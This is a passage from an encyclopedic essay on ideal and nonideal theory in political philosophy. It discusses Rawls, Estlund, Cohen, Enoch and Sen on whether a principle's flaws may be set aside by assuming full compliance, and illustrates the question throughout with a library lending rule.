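# Ideal and nonideal theory: when may a principle's flaws be left to ideal conditions?

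## Rawls's division between ideal and nonideal theory

In political philosophy, ideal theory tries to describe perfect justice. Nonideal theory deals with what is better, what to aim at and what people may do when conditions are not ideal. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the two terms their present use in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). Philosophers have since extended them from the justice of institutions to personal conduct.

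The distinction bears on a common way of defending a principle. When a critic points out a flaw, the defender admits it but replies that it would not exist if people complied with the principle, if circumstances were better, or if those who had to judge knew all the facts. A deferred flaw is one that someone admits now but expects to disappear under ideal conditions. It is hard to tell when deferring a flaw answers the criticism rather than avoiding it.

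If a library lends each of its 1,000 books once a month, without deposits or fines, it loses nothing as long as borrowers return everything. If they fail to return 2% of loans, the stock shrinks by 2% each month, leaving about 785 books after a year (1,000 × 0.98¹²) and fewer than half after three years. The critic concludes that the rule is bad. Its defender replies that borrowers who keep books are breaking the rule, so the fault lies with them. That is true, but it would be equally true if the library left its doors unlocked at night with a notice asking people not to steal.

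Rawls made the best-known case for theorising on the assumption that people will comply. He also attached conditions to that assumption, some of which the library's defender would find hard to meet.

### Principles for people who comply

Rawls wanted principles for the "basic structure" of society, meaning the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, which together determine people's rights and much of what they can expect from life. To find these principles, he proposed a thought experiment called the original position, in which the parties must agree, once and for all, on principles for the society they will live in. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their own class, wealth, talents, religion, temperament and generation, but not the general facts of economics, politics and psychology. Each tries to secure as large a share as possible of "primary goods",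 such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful to people whatever else they want. Because nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage, Rawls considers whatever the parties agree on to be fair.

Rawls argues that the parties in the original position would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the most extensive system of equal basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for others. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if there is fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities benefit the worst off. The first principle has priority, so a society may restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty, not for greater wealth.

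The parties choose principles on the assumption that everyone will comply with them. Rawls calls this strict compliance, though "full compliance" is now the usual term. He calls a society "well-ordered" if it meets this condition and a publicly shared conception of justice actually governs its main institutions. When the parties compare principles, they ask what each would lead to if people followed it, and they discount failures to comply as exceptions. Someone who compared lending rules in the same way would see advantages in a library without fines, because if every book is returned, a system of fines takes up staff and borrowers' time and recovers nothing.

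Rawls's ideal also assumes favourable circumstances, meaning economic, technological and cultural conditions good enough for a society to carry out the principles. He admits that the strict priority of liberty suits such conditions and may not suit poorer ones. *First steps toward a nonideal theory of justice* (2014), which extends his method to unjust societies, identifies a further assumption that readers often overlook. Rawls takes for granted the "circumstances of justice", under which cooperation is both possible and necessary: people share a territory, they are willing to cooperate, and goods are scarce but not desperately so. Those circumstances may be missing in a failed state, or after an environmental collapse that leaves too little for everyone to survive, yet people there can still ask what a fair response would be.

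The article illustrates unfavourable circumstances with slavery in the United States, which ended only with a civil war. The example fits awkwardly with the definition the article takes from Rawls, by which circumstances are favourable if a society could establish the basic liberties "provided the political will exists". Slaveholders and their allies blocked abolition in large part because they lacked that will, so the case could as easily be classed as noncompliance. The classification matters because a flaw that comes from poverty calls for assistance or patience, whereas one that comes from people's conduct calls for resistance.

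### What Rawls holds fixed

Rawls has the parties assume that everyone will comply with whatever principles they choose, but facts about human beings limit which principles they can choose. The parties know the laws of human psychology, and they must reject a conception of justice that people would not come to support even after growing up under institutions that satisfied it. Rawls calls a conception stable when it tends to produce the sense of justice on which it depends. The parties also consider what he calls the strains of commitment, and will not enter an agreement that they know they could not keep, or could keep only with great difficulty.

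Rawls's treatment of taxation is a good test of how much this restriction matters. Suppose a well-ordered society tries to make its income tax voluntary. Its citizens share a sense of justice, and each knows that the others want the arrangement to continue. Rawls still expects the scheme to fail, because no citizen can be certain that the rest are paying. Without enforcement or an official interpretation of the rules, people can easily find excuses not to pay. Those who suspect that others are holding back are tempted to do the same, and once everyone is aware of the temptation, the scheme may break down. A public system of penalties removes the ground for suspicion, even if the state never has to impose one. But penalties cost money to administer, and officials may wrongly interfere with an innocent person's liberty, so Rawls thinks a society has reason to adopt them only if instability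 would reduce its members' liberty more than the penalties do.

This is a problem for the library's defender, who hoped to use Rawls's assumption. A borrower who notices gaps on the shelves may suspect that others are keeping books, and may then feel less obliged to return her own promptly. On Rawls's reasoning, the defender has to show that borrowers would go on returning books without any assurance that others will do the same. That might be true in a village where everyone knows the librarian, but whether it is depends on the village, and nobody can settle it by stipulating that the borrowers comply.

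Rawls handles envy in two stages. He first derives his principles on the assumption that nobody feels envy. He knows this is false of actual people, but he thinks envy tends to leave everyone worse off and does not want it to shape the choice of principles. He then asks whether a society built on those principles would produce envy, and argues that it would not produce much, because its arrangements remove the conditions that cause it. Because the initial assumption is provisional, Rawls has to make this second argument, and he does, though a reader may doubt it.

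In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), a later book on relations between societies, Rawls called this combination of hope and restraint a "realistic utopia". He took the idea from Rousseau, who proposed to consider men as they are and laws as they might be. To be realistic, a conception of justice must respect the laws of nature, including those of human psychology, and achieve the kind of stability those laws allow. Its principles must also be workable. Rawls's example is the list of primary goods, because officials can observe a citizen's income and legal rights but not a whole people's overall utility. The conception is utopian in that it uses moral ideals to specify a just society, which may be far from any that exists. Rawls concedes that nobody can infer the limits of the possible from the present world alone, since people can change their institutions, so anyone who describes a realistic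 utopia must rely partly on conjecture.

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls also leaves a flaw in his own theory to ideal conditions. A theory of justice for separate peoples, each in charge of its territory, seems to leave out those who want or need to cross the borders. Rawls answers that immigration would cease to be a serious problem in a realistic utopia, and he explains how several of its causes would disappear. Persecution and political oppression would end in a world of just or at least decent societies. Famines often result from political failure, and decent government would prevent them. Population pressure would ease once women had education and an equal political voice. This defence is much better than the library's because Rawls names a mechanism that would remove each cause he lists. But the list is incomplete, as he half admits when he says that he will mention several of numerous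 causes. People also move for work, for marriage or for a milder climate, and just institutions would not stop them from wanting to. Rawls could reply that such migration is no great evil, but a theory of borders would still need rules on who may enter.

### What he leaves to nonideal theory

Rawls lists under nonideal theory punishment, just war, compensation for past wrongs, the weighing of one institutional injustice against another, and ways of opposing unjust regimes, from civil disobedience and conscientious refusal to armed resistance and revolution. He calls these the pressing and urgent matters, the ones people face in everyday life, but says his book treats only a fragment of them.

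Rawls divides nonideal theory into two parts. The first deals with natural limits and historical accidents that involve no injustice. For example, children have less liberty than adults because they cannot yet manage their affairs. The original position assumes adults who can, so the parties first choose principles for people with full powers. They then protect themselves against immaturity, injury and mental illness by agreeing on when others may decide for them. The second part deals with how to respond to existing injustice. Rawls imagines rival religious sects that are collecting weapons and forming armed bands. The government makes possession a crime and allows courts to convict anyone in whose house the weapons are found, unless the owner can prove that somebody else put them there. Ignorance is no defence. Such a statute would be outrageous in a just society, but Rawls thinks that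 citizens might accept it here if the penalties are not too severe, because the armed bands threaten their freedom more than the statute does. The principle that liberty may be restricted only for the sake of liberty still holds in these worse conditions, but the rules that follow from it change a great deal.

*First steps toward a nonideal theory of justice* reports that Simmons, a political philosopher who has written at length on Rawls's distinction, divides noncompliance more finely, into six kinds. They differ by who falls short (a society's institutions, its individual members, or a whole society in its dealings with others) and by whether the failure is deliberate or unfortunate. Crime, for example, is a deliberate failure by individuals, and insanity is an unfortunate one. Societies that fail deliberately in their dealings with others correspond to what Rawls calls outlaw states,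 which go to war whenever it serves their interests. Those that fail through misfortune correspond to his burdened societies, whose history and poverty make just institutions very hard to establish.

The boundary between ideal and nonideal theory is less clear than Rawls's lists suggest. Punishment is on the nonideal list, yet his argument about taxation leads him to say that even ideal theory needs some account of penalties. Nuclear weapons illustrate the division more clearly. Rawls thinks governments could effectively ban them among just and decent peoples, who have no cause to fight each other. But as long as there are outlaw states, he thinks well-ordered peoples need to keep some nuclear weapons to deter them. A government that disarmed while outlaw states exist, because disarmament is right under full compliance, would be applying a conclusion of ideal theory to nonideal conditions.

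For Rawls, nonideal theory is also a theory of transition. *The Law of Peoples* assigns it the task of finding steps towards the ideal that are "morally permissible and politically possible as well as likely to be effective". A proposal must meet all three conditions. The library could get most of its books back by sending bailiffs into people's homes, but few would think that permissible for the sake of a novel. A notice by the door would be permissible and easy, but would probably have little effect. Small deposits look more promising, but they keep the poorest readers away.

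### Why ideal theory comes first

Rawls holds that theorists should work out ideal theory before they turn to nonideal theory because, he says, ideal theory provides "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems". Shortly afterwards he weakens this claim, saying that he will at least assume it.

Under this claim, the ideal has several uses. One is as a benchmark for ranking imperfect options. Rawls would judge existing institutions by how far they depart from the ideal without sufficient reason, and would have citizens remove the most grievous departures first, starting with violations of basic liberty. He grants that this idea is extremely rough and that measuring the distance from the ideal rests largely on intuition. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen denied that comparing two societies requires any picture of a perfect one.

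The ideal is also the long-term goal of reform, and so limits which temporary measures are acceptable. Where circumstances do not yet allow equal liberty, Rawls accepts some restrictions, but only if the course of change leads to conditions in which they are no longer justified. Simmons has defended treating the ideal as a goal, arguing that an improvement now can prevent a greater one later.

Finally, the ideal guides how people may respond to injustice, as Rawls's discussion of unjust laws shows. He starts by asking what constitution people committed to his principles would choose. Even conscientious legislators disagree, so any workable constitution needs some form of majority rule, and majorities make mistakes. Those who accept such a constitution accept that it will sometimes produce unjust laws. Hence citizens of a nearly just society normally have a duty to obey even an unjust law,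 or at least not to oppose it by illegal means. But nobody choosing a constitution would agree to an injustice that fell on the same group year after year, or to the loss of basic liberties, so Rawls considers the duty doubtful for minorities who have suffered in that way. Civil disobedience then becomes an option, as an appeal to a sense of justice that the society already professes. The argument is restricted to nearly just societies, and it offers much less to people whose society has never professed such a sense of justice.

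An ideal can do one of these jobs without doing another. The librarian may use the figure of 1,000 books as a benchmark and record a shortfall of 215, even if she doesn't think lending without deposits is a sensible target for her town. Or she may keep lending without deposits as a target but think it doesn't help her decide what she may do to a borrower who has kept eleven books since March.

Rawls's best evidence for putting ideal theory first is his account of penalties. From the principle of liberty he derives the purpose of legal sanctions and a limit on them: the state may punish only people who had a fair chance to know the law and follow it. He takes this to confirm that ideal theory is fundamental, but it shows only that the principle supplies the purpose and the limit. The need for any penalties comes from a fact about mistrust between citizens. Elsewhere Rawls is more guarded,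 noting that the parties did not choose the principles and their order of priority with injustice in mind, and that "it is possible that they no longer hold" where injustice is present. Theorists therefore need some way to find out whether the principles hold there, and a description of the ideal cannot provide one by itself.

*The Value of Ideal Theory*, a chapter in defence of Rawls, makes the priority claim easier to assess by distinguishing two kinds of ideal theory. Ideal-method theory reasons from assumptions that do not match the actual world, such as full compliance. Ideal-content theory gives criteria for whether an institution is perfectly just. The chapter defends each on separate grounds. Assuming full compliance helps to keep distributive justice, which concerns who should have what, apart from retributive justice, which concerns what wrongdoers deserve. This separation is useful,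 as when a librarian decides how many books each reader may borrow before setting the fines. But it justifies only taking the questions one at a time, not stopping after the easier one. The priority claim rests on ideal-content theory, which the chapter argues is plausibly necessary for a systematic grasp of nonideal problems.

### Three contrasts under one name

For decades philosophers used Rawls's terms more than they examined them. In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), Simmons complained that two recent books on Rawls, 585 and 550 pages long, gave the distinction no more than a passing reference. When the debate grew, participants often meant different things by the distinction. In *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012), Valentini found that the name covered at least three different contrasts.

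The contrast between full and partial compliance concerns what people owe when others do not do their part. Valentini's three examples suggest different answers. Sandra is rich and lives in an unjust society where many are poor. Poverty would end if every rich person gave a fair share, but nobody else gives. Sandra could give far more at little cost to herself and lift many more people out of poverty, and most readers will think she should. Hugh spends five hours a week campaigning for reform, which is his fair share. The cause needs more campaigners, but extra hours from him would barely help, so it is unclear whether he must add any. Jason could protest against the unjust imprisonment of an activist, but nobody will join him, so he would earn hostility and change nothing. Perhaps he need not protest at all. Knowing each person's share under full compliance does not settle any of these cases.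 Valentini suggests that people should do what is reasonably within their power, and allows that what is reasonable varies with the situation.

The contrast between utopian and realistic theory concerns which facts may limit a principle of justice. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that no facts may, and that feasibility matters only later, when people decide what to do. Rawls admits some facts, among them moderate scarcity and limited altruism. Political realists want to admit many more, including selfishness and the workings of power. Valentini thinks the number of facts to admit depends on the question being asked. Suppose justice requires the wealthy to give away 60% of their income, but they are too selfish to give more than 1%. A theorist looking for a rule that will work this year has to take their selfishness into account, but one who wants to know how badly the wealthy are behaving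 must leave it out, because a standard of 1% would hide most of the wrong.

End-state theory describes a final goal, while transitional theory identifies improvements to current conditions. Rawls's remarks about gradual steps and Sen's doubt about whether the final goal is necessary both concern this distinction.

The library's defender could be making any of these kinds of claim. She may mean that the rule works when borrowers comply, which is true but has little bearing on the borrowers she has. She may mean that a lending rule's merit need not depend on facts about borrowers at all, which is a philosophical thesis and needs an argument. Or she may mean that the town should eventually lend on trust, in which case she can support deposits for now without contradicting herself. Someone who shifts between these claims can seem to have an answer to every objection.

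Rawls is responsible for some of the confusion. Laurence (2017), in *Constructivism, Strict Compliance, and Realistic Utopianism*, argues that Rawls conflates two ideas, a theory for people who strictly comply and a theory of the best society that is realistically possible. The two use different criteria to classify cases, address different concerns and have different practical results. Laurence finds the realistic utopia well motivated and strict compliance problematic, and proposes to keep the division between ideal and nonideal theory without defining ideal theory by compliance. Rawls's argument about taxes lends this some support, because it works out what a just society needs by considering how compliance might fail.

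### Which assumptions set a flaw aside

Critics of ideal theory often say that it idealizes. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, many writers distinguish idealization from abstraction. Abstraction means leaving details out of a description without saying anything false, while idealization means assuming something false about the thing described, usually something better than the truth. For example, an account of the library that omits the titles of its books is abstract, but one that assumes every borrower returns every book, when 2% of loans never come back, is idealized. Any general theory has to abstract, and the more serious complaints, such as Charles Mills's charge that ideal theory hides injustice, concern idealization.

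A false assumption may or may not do harm. To tell which, it helps to ask why the theorist makes it, and recent work on the debate sorts assumptions by purpose. A perfection assumption describes a feature that an ideally just society must have. A scope assumption marks where the ideal applies. A feasibility assumption adjusts the ideal to what people can achieve and keep up. A simplifying assumption makes the problem easier to think about. All four kinds appear in Rawls's work and, on a small scale, in the story of the library.

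| Purpose | Example in Rawls | Example in the library | Effect on a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfection | Full compliance | Every borrower returns every book | Flaws due to disobedience drop out |
| Scope | Favourable circumstances | The town can pay for a building and staff | Flaws that appear only in worse conditions drop out |
| Feasibility | Human psychology, stability | Borrowers forget, and notice what others do | Flaws stay in, and may rule the principle out |
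| Simplification | A society closed to the outside | No purchases, one loan per book each month | The verdict should not change |

Only perfection and scope assumptions set a flaw aside on purpose. Both have legitimate uses. A society full of crime is not perfectly just, so anyone describing perfect justice has to describe a society without it. And it would be odd to reject equal liberty because people in a famine cannot make full use of it. But it is a mistake to apply the result to conditions where the assumption fails. A defender who has shown that lending on trust is part of a perfect library has not yet given any reason to lend on trust in a library that loses twenty books a month. Scope assumptions can also be abused in another way, because a defender can define "favourable" conditions after the fact to cover all and only the places where the principle works.

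Feasibility assumptions have the opposite effect. Rawls holds human psychology fixed, so his theory must take certain human weaknesses into account, and the voluntary income tax fails for this reason. Dropping these assumptions makes the principle easier to defend but harder to apply.

A simplifying assumption should be harmless, and one can check this by changing it. If the library buys twenty new books every month while 2% of loans still go missing, purchases balance losses and the stock stays at 1,000. The stock no longer falls to 785, so that figure depended on a simplification. The flaw remains, because the library still loses 240 books a year and now pays to replace them. Rawls's assumption of a closed society is harmless for some purposes but not others. It matters little to an argument for freedom of conscience, but it would remove the subject of a theory of migration. Rawls himself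 adopts it only "for the time being" and warns that relations between states may require different principles.

Philosophers disagree about where full compliance belongs in this scheme. The table lists it as a feature of perfect justice. Others hold that assessing any principle means asking what happens when people follow it, and that what happens when they don't is a fact about the people. On that view, the missing books are not evidence against the library's rule, however many there are. But one can also assess a principle by how much compliance it can reasonably be expected to get. If borrowers keep one book in fifty under a rule, those losses are then among the rule's effects.

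## Whether human failings count against a principle

Someone who blames the borrowers rather than the lending rule for the missing books assumes that a requirement can be sound even though many people will never meet it. Estlund (2011) defends that assumption in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, arguing that a demanding theory of justice could be true even if people were by nature too selfish to live up to it.

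Estlund rejects what he calls the human nature constraint, the view that a political theory is false if it makes demands that people will never meet because of their natural motives. Critics have long used this constraint against socialism. Socialists have often accepted it and replied that people are less selfish than the critics think, or would be in a better society. Estlund grants, for the sake of argument, that people are as selfish as the critics say, but denies that this has any bearing on whether the theory is true.

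### Being unwilling and being unable

Estlund's example is an economy that the political theorist Joseph Carens devised. Taxes leave everyone with the same income, yet citizens still earn as much as they can before tax, knowing that the state will divide the proceeds equally. If people behaved in this way, a society could combine equality with efficient markets and individual freedom. Suppose that justice requires a society to set up this economy and live by it. The critic objects that hardly anyone would work so hard for money they could not keep. Estlund's reply comes down to five premises:

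1. People have a duty to do only what they can do, or, as philosophers put it, "ought" implies "can". Estlund accepts this for the sake of argument, so he agrees that a theory of justice is false if a society lacks the ability to do what it requires.
2. People who will not do something may still be able to do it. If they could do only what they actually do, nobody would ever fail in a duty.
3. People who cannot bring themselves to do something may still be able to do it.
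4. When nothing but selfishness stops someone from bringing himself to do his duty, he still has the duty.
5. If one person's selfishness does not cancel a duty, it makes no difference how many others are selfish in the same way, even if everyone is.

If all five are true, selfishness does not refute Carens's economy as a theory of justice, however natural selfishness may be.

The claim that people can do what they cannot bring themselves to do sounds odd, but it depends on a definition of ability under which a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. By this definition, nobody is able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, because persistence does not improve the odds on a single draw, although someone might draw it by luck. A man too uncaring ever to help his neighbour is able to help her, because he would succeed if he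 tried.

Estlund tests the argument on Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road because that is easier than wrapping it and putting it out for collection. Bill says he wishes he had more willpower but cannot bring himself to stop. He has no phobia, compulsion or illness, and Estlund leaves open whether such conditions would cancel a duty. Bill is just very selfish, and few readers will think this permits him to go on dumping. Suppose Nina and Kim make the same plea. If it fails for Bill, it fails for them too, and it would still fail if every human being made it.

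The example is persuasive partly because Bill is asked to do so little. Carens's citizens would have to give up far more. One critic pointed out that, under Carens's scheme, a composer whose music nobody wanted would be failing in his duty if he did not find better-paid work, and Carens later relaxed the requirement. Estlund accepts that a duty can be too demanding to be genuine. But he thinks this is a moral judgement about how much of their lives people may keep for their own projects, one that would hold even if composers found it easy to stop composing. If a motive became permissible just by being natural, cruelty would be permissible in a species that was cruel by nature.

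Some failings reduce blame. Suppose someone could save several lives by crossing a glass bridge high above a canyon, but is too afraid of heights to do it. Estlund thinks her fear may excuse her, though she still ought to have crossed. But the fear would not excuse her if she could overcome it to save a cat, or to save only people of her own race.

Rawls, by contrast, allows human psychology to limit what justice can require. Estlund asks what would follow if talented people naturally resented anyone less talented who was equally well off, and so withheld their cooperation. The parties in Rawls's original position would have reason to choose principles that rewarded talent, and Rawls would have to call a society perfectly just if it followed them. Estlund grants that such a society might be wise to accommodate the resentment, but denies that doing so would make it just. A follower of Rawls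 can reply that principles of justice are meant for human beings to live by. Estlund answers that a standard can apply to human beings even if they always fall short of it.

Building human failings into a principle also carries a practical risk, because theorists may misjudge which failings are permanent. Weinberg, in *A Little Reality is a Dangerous Thing*, cites psychological research finding that people tend to prefer existing arrangements because they exist, and to assume that people get what they deserve. In one experiment, subjects tended to think that the winner of a lottery had worked harder than the loser, even though they knew the draw was random. Theorists with the same biases could mistake an injustice for something unchangeable and design their principles around it.

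May (2021), in *Why Strict Compliance?*, defends the assumption of full compliance without appealing to a distant ideal. He starts from the idea that people who cooperate on fair terms are answerable to one another, so each may demand that the others follow the rules. In a firm whose workers set their own rules, a worker who shirks is answerable to her colleagues, whereas in a firm run entirely by its managers she answers only to them. May argues that rules which support such demands must be worked out on the assumption that everyone will follow them. For example, if a washing-up rota already allowed for one flatmate's laziness, the others would have no ground for complaint when he left his plates in the sink. But May says that arguments for particular tax codes, speed limits and workplace safety regulations should not assume full compliance. Lending rules seem to belong in this second group.

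### Cohen on facts and principles

G. A. Cohen made a broader claim than Estlund's, that the most basic principles do not depend on facts of any kind. *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, sets out his argument in three steps. If a fact gives someone a reason to accept a principle, there is an explanation of why it does. That explanation relies on a more basic principle, which the person would still accept if the fact were false. If the more basic principle also depends on a fact, the same reasoning applies to it, but Cohen thinks this soon leads to a principle that depends on no fact.

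A librarian, for example, thinks the library should lend books without a deposit because some readers cannot afford one. That fact matters to her because she believes poverty should not keep people from reading. If everyone in town became rich, she would no longer need the lending rule, but she would still hold that belief. And if she held it only because reading helps people manage their lives, one could ask why that matters, and ask the same about each further reason.

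Some critics consider Cohen's claim trivial because one can always make a principle independent of a fact by writing the fact into it, as in "if some readers cannot afford deposits, lend without them", but that explains nothing. The objection is weaker when the more basic principle also covers other cases. The librarian's principle, for example, would also count against charging for admission. *On the Theoretical Significance of G. A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* (2017) replies to a related complaint, that the claim would matter little even if it were true. It argues that the claim would give considerable support to value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values.

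Even if Cohen is right, facts about how people behave can still count against a particular rule. For example, a town might follow the principle that it should choose whichever lending rule will put the most books in readers' hands, given how borrowers will act. The principle itself need not depend on any fact about borrowers, but which rule it selects depends entirely on such facts. Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, accordingly treats Cohen's claim as one about the foundations of morality, compatible with any view about whether theorists should assume compliance.

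Cohen allowed facts a large role at a later stage. He distinguished principles of justice from rules of regulation, which a society adopts after weighing justice against other values and considering what it can achieve. As Valentini explains, justice for Cohen is one value among several and does not by itself determine what anyone should do. His dispute with Rawls may therefore be partly verbal, since what Rawls calls principles of justice might just be what Cohen calls rules of regulation. Valentini thinks the difference may also be substantive, because people usually take claims of justice to be especially weighty and to give someone a right. In the library, both sides might agree that deposits are the best available rule. Cohen could still say that they are unjust to readers who cannot pay, which would give the town a reason to keep looking for something better.

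### Professor Procrastinate

Even if a principle can be true when people will not follow it, that does not settle what anyone should do about it. Philosophers often discuss this question through a case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. A journal asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and he owes it to the journal to accept and write the review. He could easily do both, but if he accepts, he will keep putting off the review and never write it.

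Suppose that a finished review from Procrastinate is worth 10 to the journal. A prompt refusal is worth 6, because the editor can ask someone less qualified, and accepting but never writing the review is worth 0. It seems that he should accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But it also seems that he should decline, because he will not write the review if he accepts, so accepting will in fact give 0 and declining will give 6.

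These two judgements contradict each other only if a duty to do two things together implies a duty to do each separately. Jackson and Pargetter deny that it does, and Estlund agrees. He points out that steak with steak sauce may be good, while the sauce may be worth nothing without the steak. Similarly, it can be true both that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review and that he ought not to accept.

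Actualists say that he ought to decline, because they judge each option by what will actually happen if he takes it. Possibilists judge it by what he could go on to do, and say that he ought to accept. Both positions are uncomfortable, since actualism allows him to avoid a task by citing his own bad habits, while on possibilism he ought to accept even though the journal will end up with nothing. Estlund takes no side, because he needs only the point about duties to do two things together.

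That point lets him defend Carens's economy while agreeing that no government should introduce it. A society may have a duty to set up the economy and work hard under it, even if setting it up would be a mistake when nobody will work. Estlund uses the term "institutional principle" for a description of institutions that a society ought both to set up and to comply with. An institutional proposal recommends actually setting them up, and he considers any such proposal worthless if it ignores how people will behave. He answers the complaint that his principle gives no guidance by pointing out that the professor's duty gives none either. Nobody doubts that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, even though that duty does not tell him how to answer the editor if he is not going to write it.

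The library's defender can use this argument to say that the town ought to lend without deposits and return every book, and the missing books do not prove her wrong. But it does not follow that the town should stop taking deposits, any more than it follows that the professor should accept.

### When other people will break the rule

The same professor decides whether to accept the review and then fails to write it. In politics, different people usually do these two things, and Enoch argues that this changes the problem. He imagines that Professor Procrastinate has an assistant who decides which requests to accept. The assistant ought to decline this one, and that isn't puzzling, because she is not making allowances for her own faults. For her, the professor's habits are part of the circumstances, like a delay in the post.

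Enoch generalises the point with the case of a child drowning in a swimming pool. An ordinary swimmer may leave the rescue to the lifeguard, but if he knows that the lifeguard will not jump in, he has to do it himself. Asking first whether she is breaking her duty or has a good reason not to act would be out of place, because the child needs help either way. Enoch concludes that, in deciding how to treat one person, it matters what third parties will do, but not in itself whether they would be doing wrong.

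A speed limit shows what this means for lawmaking. Suppose that, all things considered, nobody should drive faster than 110 kilometres per hour. If drivers complied, the limit should be 110. But if they usually go about 10% over any limit, a limit of 110 will produce speeds of about 121, and a limit of 100 will produce speeds of about 110. In Enoch's view, it may then be better to set the limit at 100. The drivers are at fault, but setting the limit at 110 for that reason would make the roads more dangerous. The librarian has the same kind of choice. She needs to know how many books will go missing, and that number is the same whether or not the borrowers are to blame.

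Enoch limits his conclusion to third parties because wrongdoing can matter in closer relationships. It may affect how much force a victim can use against an attacker, and whether the state may punish someone. In one borderline case, a shopkeeper wants to dismiss an assistant who is driving customers away, and whether he may do so seems to depend on whether the customers dislike her slow service or her race. Wrongdoing can also matter indirectly, because making allowances for bad behaviour sometimes encourages more of it.

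Liam Murphy rejects Enoch's conclusion for duties to help people in need, such as giving to famine relief. He thinks no one has to give more than they would if everyone did their part, because it is unfair to expect some people to give more when others give too little. Enoch replies that this unfairness is between the donors. The hungry person also has a claim on each donor, and that claim does not weaken when other donors keep their money.

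None of this contradicts Estlund, as Enoch acknowledges. Estlund's claim concerns what society as a whole ought to do, and people cannot escape a duty by announcing that they will not perform it. But if a theory also covers what the state should do, or what a decent citizen should do among less decent ones, then other people's failings bear on whether the theory is true. Enoch thinks a political philosophy with no answer to "What ought I to do?" hardly deserves to be called one. According to a review by Wiens (2022), Laurence similarly argues in a later book that any theory of justice must explain how to respond justly to wrongdoing, and so must allow for some noncompliance.

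The roles are not always easy to separate. A town councillor who votes on a library's lending rule may also have overdue books. She can treat other borrowers' habits as part of the circumstances, but not her own. Enoch calls such people entangled agents and offers no general formula for them, but advises keeping track of whose failure and whose duty are in question.

### What people and groups can do

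Estlund's argument also depends on his definition of ability, which David Wiens has criticised. Wiens describes Claudia, who has calmly concluded that writing a book is the best thing she could do with her life. When she meets obstacles, she cannot bring herself to go on. By Estlund's definition she is able to write the book, because she would tend to succeed if she did not give up. Wiens argues that a weakness can limit what justice demands of people who have honestly tried to overcome it and failed. Estlund (2015) responds that his main aim was to refute the human nature constraint, which takes only one counterexample, such as Bill. This reply seems right about Bill, who has hardly tried, but it does less to settle Claudia's case, because the condition that she does not give up removes the difficulty she faces.

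The step from Bill to everyone else is another weak point in the argument. Southwood's *The Relevance of Human Nature* describes the constraint as a claim about what people cannot bring themselves to do because of human nature. Bill's laziness may be peculiar to him, in which case it is not a counterexample by itself and Estlund needs the queue behind Bill. Southwood concludes that Estlund's objection to the constraint fails, but that the way it fails suggests another means of resisting appeals to human nature. The queue is also open to doubt because numbers can at least be evidence. If one man says that he cannot bring himself to do something, he may be making excuses, but if nobody in history has ever managed it, the task may be beyond human ability or ask too much. Estlund can accept this, since the duty would then lapse because of the inability or the excessive burden, not because the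 failing is common.

Groups raise a further difficulty. Estlund holds that a society can meet a standard only if its members are able to do what that would take, though he does not claim that this is sufficient. Each borrower can return her own book, but no borrower can make sure that all the others do. Jason, in Valentini's example, could join a protest but could not free the activist by himself. It is also unclear what it means for a whole society to try and not give up. If it means that every member tries, a society is able to do almost anything its members could achieve together, and their unwillingness is no obstacle. If it means that the government tries, the members' unwillingness limits what the society can do, much as a shortage of money would.

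The philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible if the people concerned can reach it from where they are and it would be stable once reached. Some obstacles, such as the laws of nature, rule a goal out. Others, such as poverty, existing institutions or local culture, only make success less likely and may weaken with time, so feasibility is often a matter of degree.

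Lending on trust is easy to reach, since the library could stop taking deposits tomorrow, but it is not stable, because the stock would keep shrinking. In another town, it might be stable among people who had grown up with it, but hard to reach after a history of theft and suspicion. In both cases the borrowers' unwillingness makes the arrangement less feasible, even if, as Estlund argues, it does not release them from the duty to return their books.

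### Truth and guidance

A principle can therefore be true without being a good guide to action now. Enoch compares this to a distinction utilitarians make. They hold that an action is right if it produces the greatest overall well-being, but they do not advise people to calculate well-being before every decision, because calculating takes time and people do it badly. The standard for right action can differ from the best method of choosing what to do, and if people get poor results by using the standard as a method, that does not show the standard is false.

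Murphy asks for more than this. He says, in a passage that Weinberg quotes, that an acceptable theory of justice must have acceptable implications in nonideal conditions as well as ideal ones. Weinberg objects that no theory could pass this test if it were taken literally, since a critic can always invent worse conditions until the theory gives a bad answer. He suggests that the test would be reasonable if it specified the range of conditions a theory has to handle. For a lending rule, that range would surely include borrowers who sometimes fail to return books.

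## The ideal as a standard for comparing imperfect options

A principle that gives poor guidance when people ignore it might still help them rank the options they have. Rawls thought his principles would do this, and meant the ideal to serve as a benchmark. If this works, a defender whose principle has no flaws under full compliance can still offer people who do not comply an ideal to measure themselves against, even if they never reach it.

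The philosopher Jacob Barrett states the benchmark claim as a formula for comparing two societies:

*x* is more just than *y* if and only if *x* deviates less than *y* from the ideal.

Comparisons between copies of a painting do have this form. The more faithful of two copies is the one that differs less from the original. The original has epistemic priority, because a judge who has never seen it cannot tell which copy is more faithful. It has explanatory priority, because resembling it is what makes a copy faithful. And it has methodological priority, because anyone judging copies should study it first. If justice resembled faithfulness in all these ways, theorists would have to describe a perfect society before they could compare actual ones.

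### Sen's objection

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen denies that we need an ideal to compare imperfect options. He calls theories of perfect justice "transcendental" because their aim is to identify arrangements that no others could surpass. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) quotes his view that identifying a fully just society is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing policies, strategies or institutions.

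It is unnecessary, he argues, because people can compare two things without knowing the best of their kind. They can tell which of two mountains is higher without having heard of Everest. People could see that abolishing slavery would make a society more just without agreeing on what a perfectly just one would be. It is insufficient because imperfect options fall short in different respects, and a description of the ideal does not determine how much each one matters. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture contains more red wine.

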